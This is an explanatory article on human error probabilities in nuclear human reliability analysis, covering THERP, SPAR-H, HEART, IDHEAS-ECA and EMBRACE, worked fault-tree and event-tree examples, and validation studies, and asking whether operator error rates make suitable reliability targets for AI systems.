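# Human error probabilities as reliability targets for AI systems

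## What is a human error probability?

A human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a person makes a given error when there is one opportunity to make it. An operator who closes the wrong valve once in every thousand attempts has an HEP of 0.001 for that task. Engineers estimate and use HEPs in human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for identifying possible operator errors in a system and estimating their probability. HRA developed around nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and analysts have since applied it to oil production, air traffic control and the car industry. HEPs range from about one in 100,000 for very reliable actions to 1 for certain failure. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) gives the usual starting values for skilled actions as between one in a thousand and one in a hundred.

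These figures could now also be used to decide how reliable an AI system must be before it takes over work from trained operators. The operator's own HEP is a convenient target because it already exists, but whether it is a good one depends largely on what an HEP measures and what it leaves out.

### Errors divided by opportunities

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, gave the definition as a fraction:

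HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

Suppose that operators at a plant read a pressure gauge 8,000 times in a year and write down a wrong value eight times. The human error probability (HEP) for misreading the gauge is 8 ÷ 8,000, or 0.001. The reliability of the task is 1 minus the HEP, or 0.999.

By this definition, an error is an action outside the limits set by the system. An operator may respond to an alarm in 2.3 seconds one day and 3.1 seconds the next, and if the plant can tolerate both, neither is an error. Calling an action an error does not imply blame. Some deliberate acts count as errors, such as departing from the written procedure because the operator thinks his own way is better. But Swain and Guttmann excluded malevolent behaviour, so an HEP describes people who are trying to do the job properly.

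Plants rarely have counts as clean as those in the gauge example. Swain and Guttmann used the term for any estimate of the probability, including one based on expert judgement, and usually gave a range with it. For example, 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02) meant a best estimate of 0.01 and about a 10% chance that the HEP lay outside the range.

An HEP is easy to confuse with an error rate per hour. The HEP is a probability per opportunity, while the hourly rate also depends on how often the opportunity comes up. If the plant in the example ordered a reading every five minutes, the HEP would stay at 0.001 and the expected number of misreadings would rise from eight a year to 96. Swain and Guttmann had themselves written of a "human error rate" in earlier work. They gave the term up because some readers believe that a rate must involve time. (The name of their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate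 Prediction, or THERP, still has the old word in it.)

An accident rate is also a different quantity. Suppose operators misread the gauge eight times a year, a colleague catches seven of those misreadings, and the eighth does harm only if the pressure is dangerously high at the time, which is true of one hour in a thousand. The plant can then expect about one harmful misreading in a thousand years. For this reason, Swain and Guttmann warned against equating an error with its consequences. They gave the example of an operator who spills a cup of coffee. If the coffee lands on the floor instead of the control panel, it does no damage to the plant, but the operator has made the same error, and they advised managers to treat it as a signal that prevention was due.

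### Why risk analysts needed the number

In a probabilistic risk assessment, analysts calculate how often a whole plant would fail by tracing the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and estimating the probability of each. One of their tools is the fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event at the top and branches down into the failures that would produce it. They estimate the failure probabilities of pumps and valves from engineering knowledge. But people also open valves, put them back after maintenance and respond to alarms, so some of the failures in the tree are human errors.

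An analyst who leaves those branches out in effect assumes that the operator never fails. Swain and Guttmann complained in 1980 that many analyses still did this or made unrealistic simplifying assumptions about human error, and they thought either habit could lead to dangerous conclusions.

An invented example shows how the pieces combine. An automatic valve should open to supply a tank with the cooling water it needs. If the valve does not open, an operator should open a bypass by hand.

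```
            No cooling water reaches the tank
                           |
                          AND
             ______________|______________
            |                             |
   Automatic valve fails        Operator fails to open
         to open                  the bypass by hand
         (0.002)                        (0.01)
```

The AND means that the tank goes without water only if both failures happen. If they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities to get 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or two failures in 100,000 demands for cooling. A cheaper design might have a single valve that the operator has to open and that might also stick. Either failure would then cut off the water, so the probabilities would roughly add, to about 0.012. The HEP of 0.01 would account for most of that total, though it makes only a small contribution in the first design.

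Real trees have many more branches, but the operator appears in them in the same way. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (Boring and Gertman, 2016), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes a tree for "feed and bleed", an emergency way of cooling a reactor in which relief valves let hot coolant out while pumps inject fresh water. The tree has branches for the pumps and valves, and another for the operator's failure to start the injection, with a probability of 0.006. If the reactor has also failed to shut down automatically, the probability of failing at nominally the same action is 0.04.

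The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a combination of this kind. A relief valve stuck open and coolant drained out through it. The indicator light in the control room did not show the valve's true position. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and shut off the water that was replacing the lost coolant, and part of the core melted. Staff had also failed to return the backup cooling system to service, so it was unavailable at first.

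In *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*, Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) cite industry data that attributed 51% of 180 significant nuclear events in 1983 and 1984 to human performance problems. They add that the true share is arguably higher, since many of the remaining events came from poor design or manufacture, which are also human work. Even at 51%, a risk assessment that covered only equipment would be seriously incomplete.

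### From weapons assembly to reactors

The method began at Sandia, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, where Alan Swain worked as a human factors engineer. According to Boring, Swain led a symposium on quantifying human error at the Human Factors Society's annual meeting in November 1962 and introduced an early version of THERP there. For the rest of the decade, he and his colleagues collected performance data for the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank, mainly to support the reliable assembly of nuclear weapons. In 1969 he discussed using THERP in nuclear power with Jens Rasmussen of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory.

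The first large application was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which assessed the accident risks of US commercial nuclear plants. Swain and Guttmann were its human reliability analysts. The published study only summarized their work, so readers found it hard to see how they had arrived at particular HEPs. They wrote their handbook partly to fix this. A draft went out for comment in October 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, and the final version followed in 1983. The handbook became central to plant safety assurance at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 2012 Boring still described THERP as the best known and most widely used HRA method. By then there were many other methods. A review he cites counted 39, many of which reuse features that THERP introduced.

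Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2010) observe in *Human Reliability Analysis* that HRA in its early years treated the person like any other component of the system. Swain and Guttmann, however, wrote at length about how much human performance varies, both between operators and in one operator from moment to moment, and they told users to expect broad error bounds. Still, the calculation needs a single number or distribution for the operator, just as it needs one for the valve.

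THERP also supplied much of the field's vocabulary. An error of omission is a failure to do something the task requires, such as opening a relief valve. An error of commission is a wrong action, such as stopping a reactor's emergency water injection too early for fear of overfilling. A performance shaping factor is a condition, such as stress, time pressure or training, that raises or lowers an HEP. The nominal HEP is the tabulated value for a task before the analyst adjusts it for these factors. Recovery means detecting and correcting an error before it causes harm, as when a second technician checks the first one's calibration and finds the mistake.

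Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes a second failure more likely, and it can change a result more than any of the others. In the tank example, suppose the fault that jams the automatic valve also silences the alarm that would have called the operator. The operator's chance of failing to open the bypass, given that the valve has failed, might then rise from 0.01 to 0.5. The probability that no water arrives becomes 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, fifty times the earlier answer, even though the operator is no less competent. Neglecting such connections, among operators or between operators and equipment, makes the results too optimistic, and Swain and Guttmann thought it was the most frequent mistake of inexperienced analysts.

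### The operator's figure as a target for AI

Suppose an AI system takes over the operator's branch of the tank example and fails to open the bypass once in every hundred demands. The analyst replaces the operator's 0.01 with the AI system's 0.01, and the result at the top of the tree stays the same. Because the two figures can be swapped in this way, the operator's HEP looks like a natural standard for the AI system. The rest of the discussion has to settle whether it is the right target.

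The substitution works only if the rest of the tree stays the same. The AI system would need to have the same opportunities for error, the same people in a position to catch its mistakes, and the same dependence between its failures and the valve's. Any of these can change when a machine replaces a person. For example, if an AI system had the operators' HEP of 0.001 but read the pressure gauge every second, it would misread the gauge 3.6 times an hour, thousands of times as often as the operators would.

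One possible target is parity, which requires an AI system to err no more often than the operator it replaces. This is appealing because the plant already operates with the operator's errors, but someone still has to choose the number to match. If the handbook gives 0.01 (0.002 to 0.02), a system that fails once in 100 demands matches the best estimate. But the operators at a particular plant might fail only once in 500, in which case replacing them would make failures five times as frequent, even though the failure rate would appear unchanged.

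A regulator might instead require the system to beat the figure by a margin, for example by failing half as often as the operator, or a tenth as often. A margin gives some protection if the machine's error rate has been underestimated or the operator's overestimated. It also suits people who think a machine should meet a stricter standard than a person. But the size of the margin needs a separate justification, because the HEP doesn't indicate whether it should be a factor of two, ten or a hundred.

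The remaining answer is to set the target on other grounds, for instance by starting from the harm that the plant can tolerate and working back down the tree. If the tank's owners will accept a loss of cooling on one demand in a million, and the automatic valve fails on 0.002 of demands, then the other branch may fail on at most 0.0005 of them, again assuming independence. That is one-twentieth of the operator's failure rate. If they will accept one in 10,000, the limit is 0.05, which allows a system to fail five times as often as the operator. A target set this way can be stricter or looser than parity. It does not depend on the operator's HEP, although the HEP does show how far the old arrangement fell short of the target or exceeded it.

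## How do analysts arrive at a figure such as one in a thousand?

Analysts can seldom count errors at the plant they are studying, so they usually take a figure for a similar action from a published table and adjust it for the conditions of the case. THERP, the method in Swain and Guttmann's handbook, works this way, and some later methods use its values.

The figure of one in a thousand usually applies to one small action, such as pressing a button. An operator's job consists of long sequences of such actions, along with decisions about which sequence to start. An AI system that takes over the job does all of this, so it should be compared with the total error probability for the job, which is often ten or more times larger.

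### Breaking the task into actions

The analyst begins by listing, in order, what the operator has to do. This list, called a task analysis, is based on written procedures, training documents and interviews with people who know the work. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), give the example of switching something off. An analyst can treat this as one action or split it into three: finding the switch, turning it, and checking that the green "on" light has gone out.

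The level of detail matters because THERP's tables give values for small actions. Kelly and Boring warn that analysts often misapply the method by choosing one value for a whole task without modelling its parts. Suppose each action in a ten-step procedure has an HEP of 0.001 and any single error spoils the result. The procedure then fails about once in a hundred attempts, roughly ten times as often as an analyst would estimate by using 0.001 for the whole task.

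Fully breaking down every task in a plant would take far too long, so analysts often start by giving a human failure a deliberately high probability, such as 0.5, to see whether it makes much difference to the plant's calculated risk. If it does, they do the detailed analysis.

### Looking up a value and adjusting it

For each action, the analyst finds the table and row that fit best. The row gives a nominal HEP and an error factor, which describes how uncertain the HEP is. The handbook has 27 tables. Swain and Guttmann's 1980 draft had separate tables for misreading a number on a display, writing it down wrongly, leaving a valve out of a sequence, forgetting a spoken instruction and failing to spot a colleague's mistake.

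Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), a set of course slides, quotes three of the draft's values:

| Error | HEP |
|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones | 0.003 |
| Failing to recognize that an item in front of the operator is in the wrong state | 0.01 |
| Turning a control the wrong way, under stress, when its design goes against what people expect | 0.5 |

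The last error could happen with a knob that the operator has to turn anticlockwise to raise a reading. All of these errors are brief slips, but the highest HEP is more than 150 times the lowest.

Swain and Guttmann based their tables on evidence including records from nuclear plants and other process industries, military data, simulators, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. They thought the resulting HEPs should be adequate for comparing equipment or procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. Setting a failure rate for a new machine to meet requires more accurate HEPs. If an HEP is three times too high, two designs that both depend on it may still be ranked correctly, but an AI system held to that HEP could fail three times as often as the operator and still pass.

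For actions that the handbook doesn't cover, O'Reilly's *10.4 Quantifying Human Error Probability (HEP)* suggests using historical records of similar work, advice from experienced analysts, simulated trials or figures from earlier risk assessments.

Once analysts have a nominal HEP, they multiply it by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the operator's experience. In THERP, the result is called the basic HEP. For example, a factor of 5 would raise the HEP for choosing the wrong control from 0.003 to 0.015. If the action follows an earlier failure, analysts may also need to adjust for dependence, which has five levels in THERP, from zero to complete.

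### Adding up a task of four actions

The analyst combines the actions in an HRA event tree, which shows them in order and splits into success and failure at each one. In Kelly and Boring's example, operators must close off a reactor's main cooling circuit from the system that removes leftover heat after a shutdown. They restore the signal power, restore the control power and close a valve. If they fail to close it, they can close a second valve instead.

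```
Start
 |-- Fail to restore signal power (0.01) ............ TASK FAILS
 |-- Signal power restored
      |-- Fail to restore control power (0.01) ...... TASK FAILS
      |-- Control power restored
           |-- Valve 1 closed ....................... task succeeds
           |-- Fail to close valve 1 (0.01)
                |-- Valve 2 closed .................. task succeeds
                |-- Fail to close valve 2 (0.5) ..... TASK FAILS
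```

The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in failure and then adds the products. In the table below, the middle column uses Kelly and Boring's values. The right-hand column is an added calculation that multiplies each 0.01 by 5 for a crew under stress.

| Path to failure | Normal conditions | Under stress |
|---|---|---|
| Signal power not restored | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Signal power restored, control power not | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |
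| Both restored, neither valve closed | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0049 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0226 |
| **Total** | **0.025** | **0.12** |

The crew fails once in 40 attempts under normal conditions and about once in eight under stress. Kelly and Boring get the same figure for normal conditions, 0.025, from a fault tree by adding 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005. Adding the probabilities is a shortcut that works well when they are small.

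The second valve has an HEP of 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the first, because the two failures are dependent. Whatever made the operators miss the first valve may well make them miss the second. If the failures were independent, with an HEP of 0.01 each, the valves would add only 0.0001 to the total. The calculation under stress does not change the 0.5, since it already applies to a crew in difficulty.

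Even with an HEP of 0.001 for each of the first three actions, the crew would fail at the whole task once in 400 attempts. If an AI system failed at the whole task once in 100 attempts, it would do better than the crew in Kelly and Boring's example, both under normal conditions and under stress. But someone who compared the system's failure rate with a table value of 0.001 would conclude that the system was ten times too unreliable.

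THERP ends with a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst makes reasonable changes to doubtful values and sees how much the total changes. In the example, cutting the HEP for the second valve from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the normal total only from 0.025 to 0.021. Halving the HEPs for the two power supplies instead would lower it to 0.015, so those are the values to check more carefully.

### Giving credit for recovery

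Kelly and Boring list second checkers, alarms and automatic safety systems as possible sources of recovery from an error. In the event tree, the analyst draws a dashed line from the failed action back to the success path and includes the probability that the recovery fails.

Suppose a supervisor checks both power supplies in the example and overlooks a failure one time in ten (an invented figure). The probability of an uncorrected failure drops from 0.01 to 0.001 for each supply, and the total for the task falls from 0.025 to about 0.007. Most of what remains comes from the valves, which the supervisor doesn't check.

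Now suppose stress also makes the supervisor five times as likely to overlook a failure. The probability of an uncorrected failure becomes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for each supply, and the total is about 0.07. With the supervisor, stress makes the task about ten times as likely to fail, compared with about five times without the supervisor, because it makes errors more likely in both the action and the check.

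The figure for the same task can therefore be 0.025 or 0.007, depending on whether it includes recovery. If the supervisor will check an AI system's work in the same way, the comparable figure is the operators' 0.025. If the AI system also replaces the supervisor, it has to achieve 0.007 to match the operators and supervisor together.

### Medians, means and error factors

THERP treats each tabulated HEP as the median of a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of the HEP follows a bell curve. The true value is as likely to lie above the median as below it. The error factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median, which equals the ratio of the median to the 5th percentile. Kelly and Boring give the example of an HEP of 0.001 with an error factor of 5. The analyst divides and multiplies 0.001 by 5 to get a range from 0.0002 to 0.005, which has a 90% chance of containing the true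 value.

The upper part of this range is much longer than the lower part, which pulls the mean above the median. To convert one to the other, the analyst first finds σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm:

σ = ln(error factor) ÷ 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2)

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. For an error factor of 3, σ is 1.099 ÷ 1.645 = 0.668, and the mean is exp(0.223) = 1.25 times the median. The effect grows quickly with the error factor, as these results for a median of 0.001 show:

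| Error factor | 5th to 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00033 to 0.003 | 0.00125 |
| 5 | 0.0002 to 0.005 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 0.0027 |

Analysts can convert median HEPs to means before putting them into a plant's risk model. The mean is better for predicting the number of errors because it gives proper weight to the chance that the true HEP is much higher than the median.

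The same "one in a thousand" can correspond to quite different expected error rates. If it is the median and the error factor is 10, the expected number of errors in a thousand opportunities is 2.7. An AI system known to make two errors in a thousand opportunities would then be worse than the operator's median but better than the operator's mean. A parity target therefore has to specify whether the system should match the median or the mean.

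### SPAR-H

THERP takes time and offers analysts many choices, and NRC analysts often use a simplified method, SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis). SPAR-H derives its values from THERP but reduces them to two starting points, an HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Diagnosis covers all of the operator's thinking, from interpreting a confusing set of instruments to deciding to act. The NRC still uses human reliability analysis in this kind of work, and its handbook on internal events, revised in December 2025, covers it (NRC, 2025).

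*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that the 0.001 comes from error rates for simple actions, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Most of the human failures in the NRC's plant models involve much more thought, so the guidance tells analysts to include both diagnosis and action unless there is a good reason to leave one out. Under normal conditions, the two add up to about 0.011, and roughly nine-tenths of that comes from diagnosis.

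The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors:

- available time
- stress
- complexity
- experience and training
- procedures
- the design of controls and displays
- fitness for duty
- work processes.

Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for a normal rating. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to change a rating only when they have enough information and the factor drives performance. They also warn against counting one difficulty twice. For example, if a task takes longer because it is complex, the analyst should usually adjust for complexity or lack of time, not both.

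Time can make an especially large difference. Suppose an average crew needs 25 minutes to diagnose a certain fault. The SPAR-H worksheet then gives these HEPs for diagnosis:

| Time available | SPAR-H rating | Multiplier | HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Barely adequate | 10 | 0.1 |
| 25 minutes | Nominal | 1 | 0.01 |
| 40 minutes | Extra | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 60 minutes | Expansive | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

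The crew's HEP falls by a factor of 1,000 between 15 minutes and an hour. In the final version of THERP, the probability of failing to diagnose a fault also falls as the available time increases, but along a curve. The sharp steps in SPAR-H are artificial. An extra minute can move a case across a boundary and change the HEP tenfold, and Whaley and colleagues caution analysts not to rely on time estimates more precise than their knowledge.

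Kelly and Boring consider a crew that must restore a plant's service water with just enough time, under high stress and in a highly complex situation. They assume that the diagnosis is relatively simple and calculate the HEP for the action alone. The multipliers for time, stress and complexity are 10, 2 and 5, which together raise the HEP from 0.001 to 0.1.

If the analyst included a diagnosis under the same conditions, multiplication would give 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure. One more difficulty would push the "probability" above 1, which is impossible. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases in which three or more factors make performance worse:

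HEP = (N × F) ÷ (N × (F − 1) + 1)

N is the nominal HEP and F is the product of all the multipliers. The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the result can never exceed 1. For the diagnosis, it gives 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.5. For the action, it gives 0.091 instead of 0.1.

SPAR-H also treats its HEPs as means, so its 0.001 is not quite equivalent to a 0.001 in THERP's tables, which would have a mean of 0.00125 if its error factor were 3.

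### HEART and IDHEAS-ECA

Among the many other methods, HEART and IDHEAS-ECA are useful to compare with THERP because they divide up the problem differently.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from the 1980s. The analyst matches the whole task to one of a short list of generic descriptions instead of breaking it into small actions. Each description has a nominal human error probability (HEP). These range from 0.55, for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed with no real idea of the consequences, to 0.00002, for responding correctly to a system when an automated supervisory system provides an accurate reading of its state.

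The analyst then looks for conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of the maximum effect applies to the case:

HEP = nominal HEP × [(M₁ − 1) × P₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × P₂ + 1] × …

M is the maximum multiplier for a condition and P is the proportion, from 0 to 1. Suppose a task has a nominal HEP of 0.001 and a shortage of time could make errors up to 11 times as likely. If the analyst thinks the shortage is 40% as bad as it could be, the multiplier is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the HEP becomes 0.005. At 80%, the multiplier would be 9 and the HEP 0.009. Two analysts who agree about everything except this proportion can therefore get answers that differ by nearly a factor of two.

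IDHEAS-ECA (the Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment) is a newer NRC method. The NRC lists 20 factors for it, compared with eight for SPAR-H. The 20 include mental fatigue, interruptions, staffing, noise, and whether the equipment clearly shows its state to the people using it.

An IDHEAS-ECA analysis separates running out of time from making a mistake:

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pₜ) × (1 − P꜀)

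Pₜ is the probability that the crew needs more time than it has. P꜀ is the probability that the crew fails even with enough time, because of an error in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating with other teams. For example, a crew may have 30 minutes for a job that usually takes 20, but need more than 30 on 2% of occasions. If P꜀ is 0.001, the HEP is about 0.021, and almost all of it comes from running out of time. An AI system that worked much faster could remove most of that risk even if it made as many mistakes as the crew.

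The NRC also put more work into the evidence behind this family of methods. For the general methodology, IDHEAS-G, NRC staff reviewed the literature extensively and documented the human error data they found.

### Which tasks have an HEP of one in a thousand?

One in a thousand is at the good end of the usual range for skilled actions, which runs from 0.001 to 0.01.

The table uses SPAR-H values to show how the error probability changes when one condition at a time is varied and the others stay normal.

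| Condition | HEP for diagnosis | HEP for action |
|---|---|---|
| Everything normal | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Extreme stress | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Highly complex task | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Inexperienced operator | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| Barely enough time | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Incomplete procedures | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Missing or misleading displays | 0.5 | 0.05 |

An HEP of 0.001 applies to a trained, rested operator who already knows what to do and must carry out one simple action, with adequate time, a usable procedure and clear controls. It can also apply to a diagnosis, but only when the crew has more time than it normally needs.

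Working out what is wrong, or diagnosis, has an HEP of 0.01 in ordinary conditions, ten times the 0.001 for a simple action such as pressing a button. A simple action with barely enough time also has an HEP of 0.01. The HEP is 0.1 for diagnosis in a hurry or by someone with little experience, and for a simple action when several difficulties come together, as in the service water example. Misleading displays, like the valve light at Three Mile Island, raise the HEP for diagnosis to 0.5, which is 500 times the figure for a simple action in ordinary conditions.

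Kelly and Boring note that hardware is typically far more reliable than human operators, and they think regulators are tempted to push HEPs lower than people can realistically achieve. If a regulator chose 0.001 as a general target for AI systems, the systems would have to match operators on simple actions, where operators are most reliable, and make only a tenth as many errors as operators on ordinary diagnosis.

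## How accurate are human error probabilities?

An analyst's estimate of a human error probability (HEP) is usually within a factor of ten of the real error rate. In the best-known test, 72% of estimates were that close. This is accurate enough to distinguish a reliable task from an error-prone one, but not to show whether an AI system that fails once in 2,000 attempts is more reliable than operators with an estimated HEP of 1 in 1,000.

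Errors in an estimate can come from the tabulated value or from the analyst, who chooses and adjusts it. Most tests measure both sources of error together.

### Where the numbers came from

Expert opinion was only one source for THERP's tables, but it accounted for a large share of the HEPs that analysts used in the 1980s. In *Human Error Probability Estimation Using Licensee Event Reports*, Voska and O'Brien (1984) noted that many HEPs in plant risk assessments were experts' best estimates that nobody had objectively validated.

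They proposed using real errors instead. US nuclear plants have to report certain unsafe or potentially unsafe events to the NRC, which by then held more than 30,000 reports. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory had already reviewed over 11,800 summaries and found 1,113 human errors. The plants had not labelled many of these as errors. One plant had blamed a pump's failure on a mechanical fault, although the pump would have worked if the operators had set its valves correctly. Reading the reports for such cases revealed several times as many errors as the plants had acknowledged.

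The number of opportunities is harder to find because nobody files a report when an operator sets a valve correctly, so the analyst has to estimate it separately. Errors that someone catches early may also go unreported. If only one error in five leads to a report, an HEP based on the reports will be one-fifth of the true value.

Expert judgement is still part of the evidence for human error probabilities. The NRC included it in the data it collected for IDHEAS-G, alongside plant records, simulator results and experiments. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and continued reliance on experts among the field's persistent limitations.

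### Tests against recorded errors

In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested THERP, HEART and JHEDI, a method used in the British nuclear industry. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes the design and results. Kirwan chose 30 tasks from a database of human errors. The error rates for 29 of these came from observing people in plants or simulators. Thirty experienced analysts, ten for each method, had two days to estimate the HEPs from written descriptions.

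About 77% of the analysts produced estimates that correlated significantly with the recorded rates. On average, 72% of an analyst's estimates were within a factor of ten, and no analyst had fewer than 60% within that range. For a task with a true HEP of 0.001, this measure would count any estimate from 0.0001 to 0.01 as a success, so two successful estimates could differ by a factor of 100. The analysts also judged their own accuracy poorly, and were underconfident as often as overconfident.

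The tasks were mostly routine maintenance work. Kirwan left out tasks that require people to reason through an unfamiliar problem, so the results provide little evidence of how well the methods predict errors in diagnosis during an accident.

Two smaller tests had similar or better results. Maguire used HEART to estimate the probability of pilot error in landing, hovering and transit, and compared the estimates with US Army aviation records. The two agreed to within a factor of ten after he adjusted the records for errors that crews had probably not reported.

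Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory in which they had to stop machines for maintenance before they broke down. The participants failed on 2.9% of occasions. THERP gave 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on the multiplier, and SLIM, a method that converts experts' ratings of working conditions into an HEP, gave 3.7%. These estimates are all within a factor of two of the observed rate, but they are averages over 12 sets of conditions. When judges ranked the 12 sets by difficulty, their ranking correlated only weakly (0.38) with the participants' results. The judges had no special expertise in the method or the task, so experienced analysts might have done better.

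These tests provide little evidence about whether a particular HEP of 0.001 is accurate. Boring and colleagues note that even 1,000 simulator trials may be too few to check such a prediction, and a plant would seldom pay for that many. If crews completed all 1,000 without an error, the true HEP could still be 0.003, since a task with that HEP has a 5% chance of producing no errors in 1,000 attempts. Researchers can make errors more frequent by adding difficulties to the scenario, but then they are measuring a different task.

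### Different analysts, different answers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, asked 15 teams to analyse the same work at a German nuclear plant. At first each team used its own approach, and the researchers could hardly compare the results because the teams had divided the work into different tasks. Some very detailed analyses missed the most important errors.

The researchers then removed the sources of disagreement one at a time. They gave every team the same errors to analyse and told them all to use THERP and SLIM. The HEPs still varied widely. Finally, they specified a single error, failing to notice that a valve had not closed, and did every step for the teams except the calculation. The HEPs were closer together but still differed considerably. Some teams had looked up the error in different THERP tables, and teams that used the same table often chose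 different rows.

In the exercise, estimates for the same error often differed by several orders of magnitude. Boring and colleagues add that the study compared only single figures, so some of the estimates might have agreed if the teams had also given their uncertainty ranges. The study also did not compare the estimates with real performance, so it could not show which team's estimates were most accurate.

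In 2006, NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* set out to address two frequent criticisms of such methods, that analysts' results lack consistency and that the methods make different assumptions. In 2026, the Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* still warned that the methods can look straightforward but need significant expertise.

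### Tests with reactor crews

Researchers used full control-room simulators to test the methods on accidents. In NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, 14 licensed crews worked through simulated accidents at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how the crews would perform (Bye 2018, *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*). The accidents were ruptures of a steam generator tube, in which reactor coolant leaks into the steam system, and losses of the feedwater that normally carries heat away. The analysts made predictions for nine actions in the first type and four in the second.

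*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* describes the spread between calculated and experimental results as "close to three digits", which presumably means nearly a factor of 1,000. With one exception, only one team used each method, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or the team.

A later study at a US plant had two teams for each of four methods and a ninth team that used a hybrid. The analysts could also visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the training staff. Four crews of five operators then went through three accidents in the plant's own simulator. Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report these results:

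| Accident | Crews that failed at the action | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water and pump seal water | 4 of 4 | Very difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then a tube rupture (one action) | 3 of 4 | Difficult |
| Loss of feedwater, then a tube rupture (another action) | 0 of 4 | Fairly difficult to difficult |
| Tube rupture alone | 0 of 3 | Easy |

Most teams ranked the actions correctly, apart from some confusion between the two hardest. Teams that used the same method usually differed by a factor of ten or less. But many underestimated the hardest action, which every crew failed. Some had not studied the accident closely enough, and others had made wrong assumptions after their interviews at the plant.

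All the teams recognized the tube rupture by itself as the easiest case, but their HEPs for it varied greatly, and a couple were far lower than the rest. Liao and colleagues think analysts lack a consensus on what the HEP should be when conditions are generally good. This matters for an AI target because one in a thousand is a figure for good conditions.

The crews' results could not settle the disagreement. Even if the true HEP for the easiest action were 0.3, three crews would all succeed about a third of the time. Liao and colleagues therefore gave more weight to whether the analysts had correctly identified what would make each action difficult.

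They attribute much of the variation within a method to decisions the method leaves to the analyst. For example, one analyst may give the crew credit for catching its own mistakes, while another, to be cautious, does not. Analysts also sometimes stretch a method to cover a difficulty it doesn't include. Studying an accident more thoroughly generally helped analysts understand it, but did not always improve the HEP.

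### Estimates from plant and simulator data

Newer projects try to replace old tables and expert opinion with larger sets of observations. Preischl and Hellmich estimated HEPs from events at German nuclear plants. The SACADA database collects operators' results from simulator training in the United States, and the Korean HuREX database collects similar data from full-scale digital simulators.

Levine (2025) says in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis* that a lack of validated models and data still makes accurate HEPs difficult to produce. Partly in response, Levine used SACADA, expert knowledge and psychological research to build models of how operators make errors. Levine checked one model against German operating experience and then compared the models with the US simulator study.

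EMBRACE, a method from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, takes its basic error probabilities directly from HuREX. In *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) criticize THERP and similar methods for relying on analysts' judgement and on outdated data from analogue control rooms. EMBRACE breaks a procedure into small tasks, with probabilities from 0.00006 to 0.015. Some of them can be set beside the values from THERP and SPAR-H given earlier:

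| EMBRACE task | EMBRACE | Closest older value |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a simple on-off control | 0.0018 | 0.003 (THERP, choosing the wrong control from an identical group) |
| Diagnosing | 0.0022 | 0.01 (SPAR-H, diagnosis) |
| Checking the state of an indicator | 0.00011 | 0.01 (THERP, failing to recognize that an item is in the wrong state) |
| Adjusting a simple continuous control | 0.015 | 0.001 (SPAR-H, action) |

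The figures for on-off controls agree to within a factor of two. For diagnosis, the simulator figure is about a fifth of the older one. Korean operators made errors in checking indicators about 1/90 as often as the THERP value would suggest, but made errors in adjusting continuous controls 15 times as often as the SPAR-H value for a simple action would suggest.

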